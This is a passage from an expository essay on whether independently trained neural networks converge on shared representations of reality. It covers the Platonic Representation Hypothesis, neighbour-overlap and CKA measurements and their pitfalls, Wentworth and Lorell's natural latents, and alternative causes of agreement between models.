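where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, t the time, η the viscosity of water and r the grain's radius. For a grain half a micrometre in radius at room temperature, N = 6 × 10²³ implies a typical drift of 5 micrometres in 30 seconds. If N were a hundred times smaller, the drift would be 50 micrometres. Another method counts the helium atoms that radium gives off and measures how much gas they make. It involves no water, grains or drift, so a mistake in one method is no reason to expect the same mistake in the other.

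If there were no molecules, the agreement would be very surprising. If each of the twelve methods after the first had a one in ten chance of giving a result near the first estimate by luck, all twelve would do so once in 10¹² tries.

The methods can be related, since they all concern the same molecules, but they must not share another cause that would make them agree even if molecules didn't exist. If such a cause would produce the agreement with probability q, the agreement can multiply the odds in favour of molecules by at most 1/q, however many methods there are. With q = 0.5, a thousand agreeing methods would at most double the odds.

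Large networks rarely meet this standard. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that complete independence of training data is unattainable for today's large models. It uses "independently trained" in the usual sense, for models that differ in design, objective, training procedure and data selection, even if some of their data come from the same sources. There is also no equivalent of Avogadro's number to compare, so researchers first have to decide what counts as agreement between two networks.

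### Comparing nearest neighbours

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things, with training data playing the role of the shadows.

A researcher can't compare a vision model's activations with a language model's number by number, because the lists have different lengths and their entries have no common meaning. Huh and colleagues compared similarities instead. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions and did the following for each picture:

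1. Find the ten other pictures that are closest to it in the vision model's activations.
2. Find the ten other captions that are closest to its caption in the language model's activations.
3. Count how many of the ten pictures belong to the ten captions, and divide by ten.

The *neighbour overlap* is the average over all the pictures. It is 1 if the two models always pick the same neighbours and about 0.01 if someone shuffles the captions.

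Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on many tasks were more alike than the weak ones. They suggest that few representations work for many tasks, that larger networks are better at finding them, and that training favours simple solutions.

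Two networks could have an overlap of 1 and still use different variables. The distances between inputs could be identical in both networks while their later layers use different directions, much as two SAEs trained with different seeds can represent the same plane with different axes.

### Similarity from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect agreement. They imagine a world made up of separate events, and a network that learns to distinguish pairs of events that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. Under some conditions, the best such network gives events a and b activations f(a) and f(b) for which

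f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a)P(b) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Suppose rain and open umbrellas each make up 1% of events, and 0.5% of pairs are rain followed by an open umbrella. If the two were unrelated, only 0.01% of pairs would be, so the ratio of P(a, b) to P(a)P(b) is 50 and its natural logarithm is 3.9. For unrelated events, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is zero.

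If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, pictures of rain occur near pictures of umbrellas exactly as often as the word "rain" occurs near the word "umbrella". A network trained only on pictures and a network trained only on text will therefore both learn the value 3.9, up to the constant, even though they share no training data.

Huh and colleagues worked out which colours tend to occur near each other in a set of small photographs, and compared the result with how language models represent colour words. Both roughly matched the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

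A picture and a description of the same thing usually contain different information, and some sentences, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech," are hard to convey in a photograph. Huh and colleagues therefore expect models to agree only to the extent that their inputs contain the same information. Consistent with this, longer captions increased the overlap between models in one of their tests.

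The formula also describes reality in a very limited sense. It gives the same value whether rain leads to umbrellas or umbrellas lead to rain, and it depends on which events reach the data. If photographers and writers pay attention to umbrellas mainly when it rains, both networks will learn a stronger connection between the two than one would find in a sunny city where people use umbrellas for shade, so the networks would agree with each other and both be wrong. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models with different kinds of input agree, but finds the Platonic claim unclear because Huh and colleagues never explain what knowledge of the world's probabilities would be, although this seems to be what the models are supposed to converge on.

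### Larger samples

The overlap depends heavily on how many pictures there are to choose from. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours of the same 1,024 pictures and captions in collections of up to 15 million. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. In a small collection, both models may pick the same car as the nearest neighbour of a car because nothing else is closer. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

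When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. The original result used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, which is also about 1%, so it measured broad similarity. Pairs of models with the same kind of input had much higher overlaps, which stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections even with only ten neighbours.

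*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline on sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures. The table shows how much the overlap of ten neighbours typically falls when the set becomes 64 times larger, based on the paper's fitted trends.

| Pair of models | Fall in overlap |
|---|---|
| Unrelated models (chance) | 98% |
| A vision model and a language model | 91% |
| Two vision models | 58% |
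| Two Pythia language models that differ only in random seed | 4% |

Fine-grained agreement held up best between models that had the most in common besides being trained on data about the same world. This weakens the convergence argument, which needs agreement between models that have little else in common. Some loss of agreement between image and text models is unavoidable, though, because a caption leaves out much of what a picture shows.

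Koepke and colleagues tried to measure how much missing information matters by giving language models computer-written captions of up to 500 words. Agreement with vision models stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. When they ranked all pairs of pictures by distance and compared the rankings, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that between vision models. Agreement was higher when they averaged each category into one point, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two rankings, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

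The original trend may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and ranked them by their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests. The newer models matched vision models less well than the trend predicted. The trend partly continued when the researchers instead ranked the models by how well they predict text.

### Other measures of similarity

Another common measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs instead of only the nearest neighbours. It is roughly the correlation between two tables, one per model, that list how similar the model's activations are for each pair of inputs. Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA can be high by chance. If two layers each spread their activations evenly over 500 dimensions, shuffling 1,024 captions still leaves an average CKA of 500/1,023, or 0.49. With 50 dimensions it is 0.05. Larger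 models often use more dimensions, so their CKA can be higher even when their activations are no more alike.

Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both problems. They shuffled the captions many times, found the best score each time, and took a threshold τ that only about 5% of these scores exceeded. They then replaced the real score s with

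(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or with zero if s was below τ. A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

Before the correction, the correlation between language models' capability and their CKA with vision models was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45, while the correlation between capability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances.

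Shi and colleagues say the correction may have removed a real trend. The threshold tends to follow the layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the layers that match best. For three sizes of the language model LLaMA-1, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, while for Pythia models it hardly changed. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, the trend kept its direction in all four model families they tested. They therefore consider it an open question whether models also converge on distances.

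You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, joined all the inputs into the shortest possible network of links for each model and compared the links across models. They found that larger models shared more links, and took this as evidence that agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this mostly repeats the earlier result.

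A measure can also overstate agreement. If activations contain at least as many numbers as there are inputs, a linear map can usually turn one model's activations into another's exactly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a measure unaffected by such maps then can't distinguish any two models. Many language models have activations with 4,096 numbers, so with 1,024 inputs such a measure would show perfect agreement between almost any two of them.

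No similarity score can establish what a representation is about. Suppose two models have a feature that is active for dogs and for foxes at dusk. It could represent dogs and be active for foxes by mistake, or it could represent "dog, or fox at dusk". Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on correlated activations can't solve it. It suggests studying how the models use their representations in tasks.

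### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from theory instead of measurements. They ask which variables two models of the same observations are guaranteed to have in common. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

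- *Mediation*: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ)P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: each part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed box is approximately natural. A thermometer gives the same reading in either half of the box, and someone who knows the temperature can infer almost nothing more about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one half from those in the other.

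In the main theorem, Alice and Bob each have a model of X₁ and X₂. The theorem assumes that their models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and divide the observations in the same way, and that both latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so it must contain anything that connects X₁ with X₂. Alice can work out her natural latent from either part, so it is something the two parts share, and Bob's latent must contain it. In the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since someone who knows X₁ can't learn anything more from it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so she must be able to work out her latent from X₁ alone. The same goes for X₂.

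Suppose a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000. The batches might contain 690 and 712 heads. Each gives a good estimate of the bias, and for someone who already knows the bias, the first batch doesn't help predict the second. The bias is therefore approximately natural. If Alice thinks of the bias as a probability of 0.7 and Bob thinks of it as odds of 7 to 3, they can translate between the two.

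Wentworth and Lorell calculate the approximation error for a simpler variable, the side that came up more often in the first batch. They assume that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell which side that was. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin, and comes mainly from coins with a bias close to 0.5. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often. This variable isn't itself natural, because it fails mediation. Among coins that favour heads, 900 heads in the first batch still make about 900 in the second much more likely than 600.

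Natural latents don't always exist, and which variables are natural depends on how the observations are divided. Suppose we have two long series of a planet's positions, separated by a long and unknown time. The planet's ellipse can be inferred from either series, and once the ellipse is known, the first series doesn't help predict where the planet is when the second begins. So the ellipse is natural, but the planet's velocity at a particular moment in one series isn't, because it can't be inferred from the other. If the observations are instead two films of a rolling ball, taken at the same moment by two cameras, the ball's velocity can be inferred from either film, so it can be part of a natural latent. The theorem takes the division as given, so it can't show that one division is the right one.

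The theorem also doesn't establish what a network computes. If Bob stores the whole first batch, the winning side is a function of what he stores, even if he never counts the heads. Likewise, a ball's speed is a function of the pixels in two video frames. In Harding's terms, the theorem guarantees Information but not Use. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited room for information will often compute natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. This is plausible, and SciNet's few neurons did learn compact variables, but Wentworth and Lorell do not prove it.

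### Other causes of agreement

Separately trained models may learn the same features because those features describe the world, but the most obvious alternative explanation is that the models share training data. Many language models learn from the same web pages, so a mistake or a stock phrase on those pages can become a feature in all of them. Comparing vision models with language models reduces this problem because one learns from images and the other from text, but it doesn't remove the problem, because people choose to photograph and write about many of the same things.

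Models could also agree because their architectures are similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had a higher CKA with each other than trained ones did, so much of the similarity CKA detects must come from the architecture. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, by contrast, untrained networks had a similarity close to zero on a different measure. Any claim about agreement therefore needs a comparison with untrained networks on the same measure. *Convergence Without Understanding* also found a CKA of 0.875 between models before they reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards, which fits the idea that models mostly represent their input in similar ways but then process it differently.

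A shared training objective can also produce agreement. Nearly all language models learn by predicting text, and many vision models learn to recognise altered versions of the same picture. In a simplified setting, Shi and colleagues proved that two networks with different objectives can rank all distances in the same order even though the distances themselves differ. *Representation biases* (2025) raises the possibility that networks agree mainly on the features that are easiest to learn, which can dominate every network's activations even if they contribute little to the computation. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation, that only a few solutions are efficient enough for any learning system to find.

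Human categories are harder to deal with because they affect nearly all the data. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see, and people point them at dogs and chairs far more often than at soil bacteria. Writers use the same categories. Networks may therefore be converging on the world as people record it. Adding satellite images and medical scans would give them more of what people choose to measure, and a network trained only on simulations of quantum particles might form concepts with no counterpart in any of that data. Physics also gives some reason to doubt that more data would lead to a single representation. Physicists use different theories for particles, gases and galaxies, and the theories don't always fit together neatly. Even the entropy of a gas, which seems independent of human categories, depends on which arrangements of molecules a physicist counts as the same.

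Defenders of the convergence argument can answer that people also designed all of Perrin's instruments. This didn't weaken his case, because people had no control over the number he measured. Human choices are a rival explanation for a feature only if they would have produced it even if the world had been different. Someone chose to film the ball, but that choice didn't determine how fast it rolled. A feature for romantic comedies, however, probably owes a great deal to film studios. Many human categories also have causes outside people. The words "dog" and "cat" are useful partly because dogs and cats don't interbreed.

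This is a good reply, but it makes the argument much more modest, because researchers then have to make the argument separately for each feature. Models of matter provide some of the better evidence, because their data depends little on everyday categories. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared models of molecules, materials and proteins that differ in design, input and training task. The models' representations became more similar as their performance improved. However, much of the data on molecules and materials comes from approximate quantum calculations, so some of the agreement may come from the approximations.

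### Separating the explanations

To find out how much the world contributes to agreement between models, researchers need to change the world and keep the other possible causes the same, which they can do in a simulation. Suppose pucks slide across a surface and collide. Each puck has a mass that the captions never mention and a team name that they do mention but that doesn't affect its motion. In a second version of the world, pucks collide as if they all had the same mass. Researchers train many networks, never using the same clip for two of them, and compare the networks in pairs. The table shows what to expect if a single cause produces all the agreement.

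| What the two networks share | If the world is the cause | If captions are the cause | If design and objective are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the laws of collision | Agree | Differ | Differ |
| Only the captions | Differ | Agree | Differ |
| Only the design and objective | Differ | Differ | Agree |

The result would probably be mixed, with representations of mass depending on the laws and representations of team names depending on the captions. Neighbour overlap would be too coarse to show this, so researchers should intervene on the variables. In the version where mass matters, if a 1 kg puck moving at 2 metres per second hits a resting 1 kg puck head-on and no energy is lost, the second puck moves off at 2 metres per second. A resting 3 kg puck would move off at 1 metre per second. Researchers could fit a linear map between two networks' representations of mass on some collisions.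 They could then use it to transfer the value for 3 kg from one network to the other during a new collision, and check whether the predicted speed of the struck puck falls from 2 to 1 metre per second.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), transformers learned tasks about cities in an artificial world, such as working out distances or angles between them. Networks that learned a single task often arranged the cities differently in their internal representations, even when they had the same task and differed only in their random seeds. Learning several tasks made the arrangements more alike. The orbit networks, which encoded different quantities depending on how many past positions they received, also suggest that training on the same world isn't enough to make networks encode the same variables. Training networks on the same tasks in several worlds would show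 how much of their agreement comes from the tasks.
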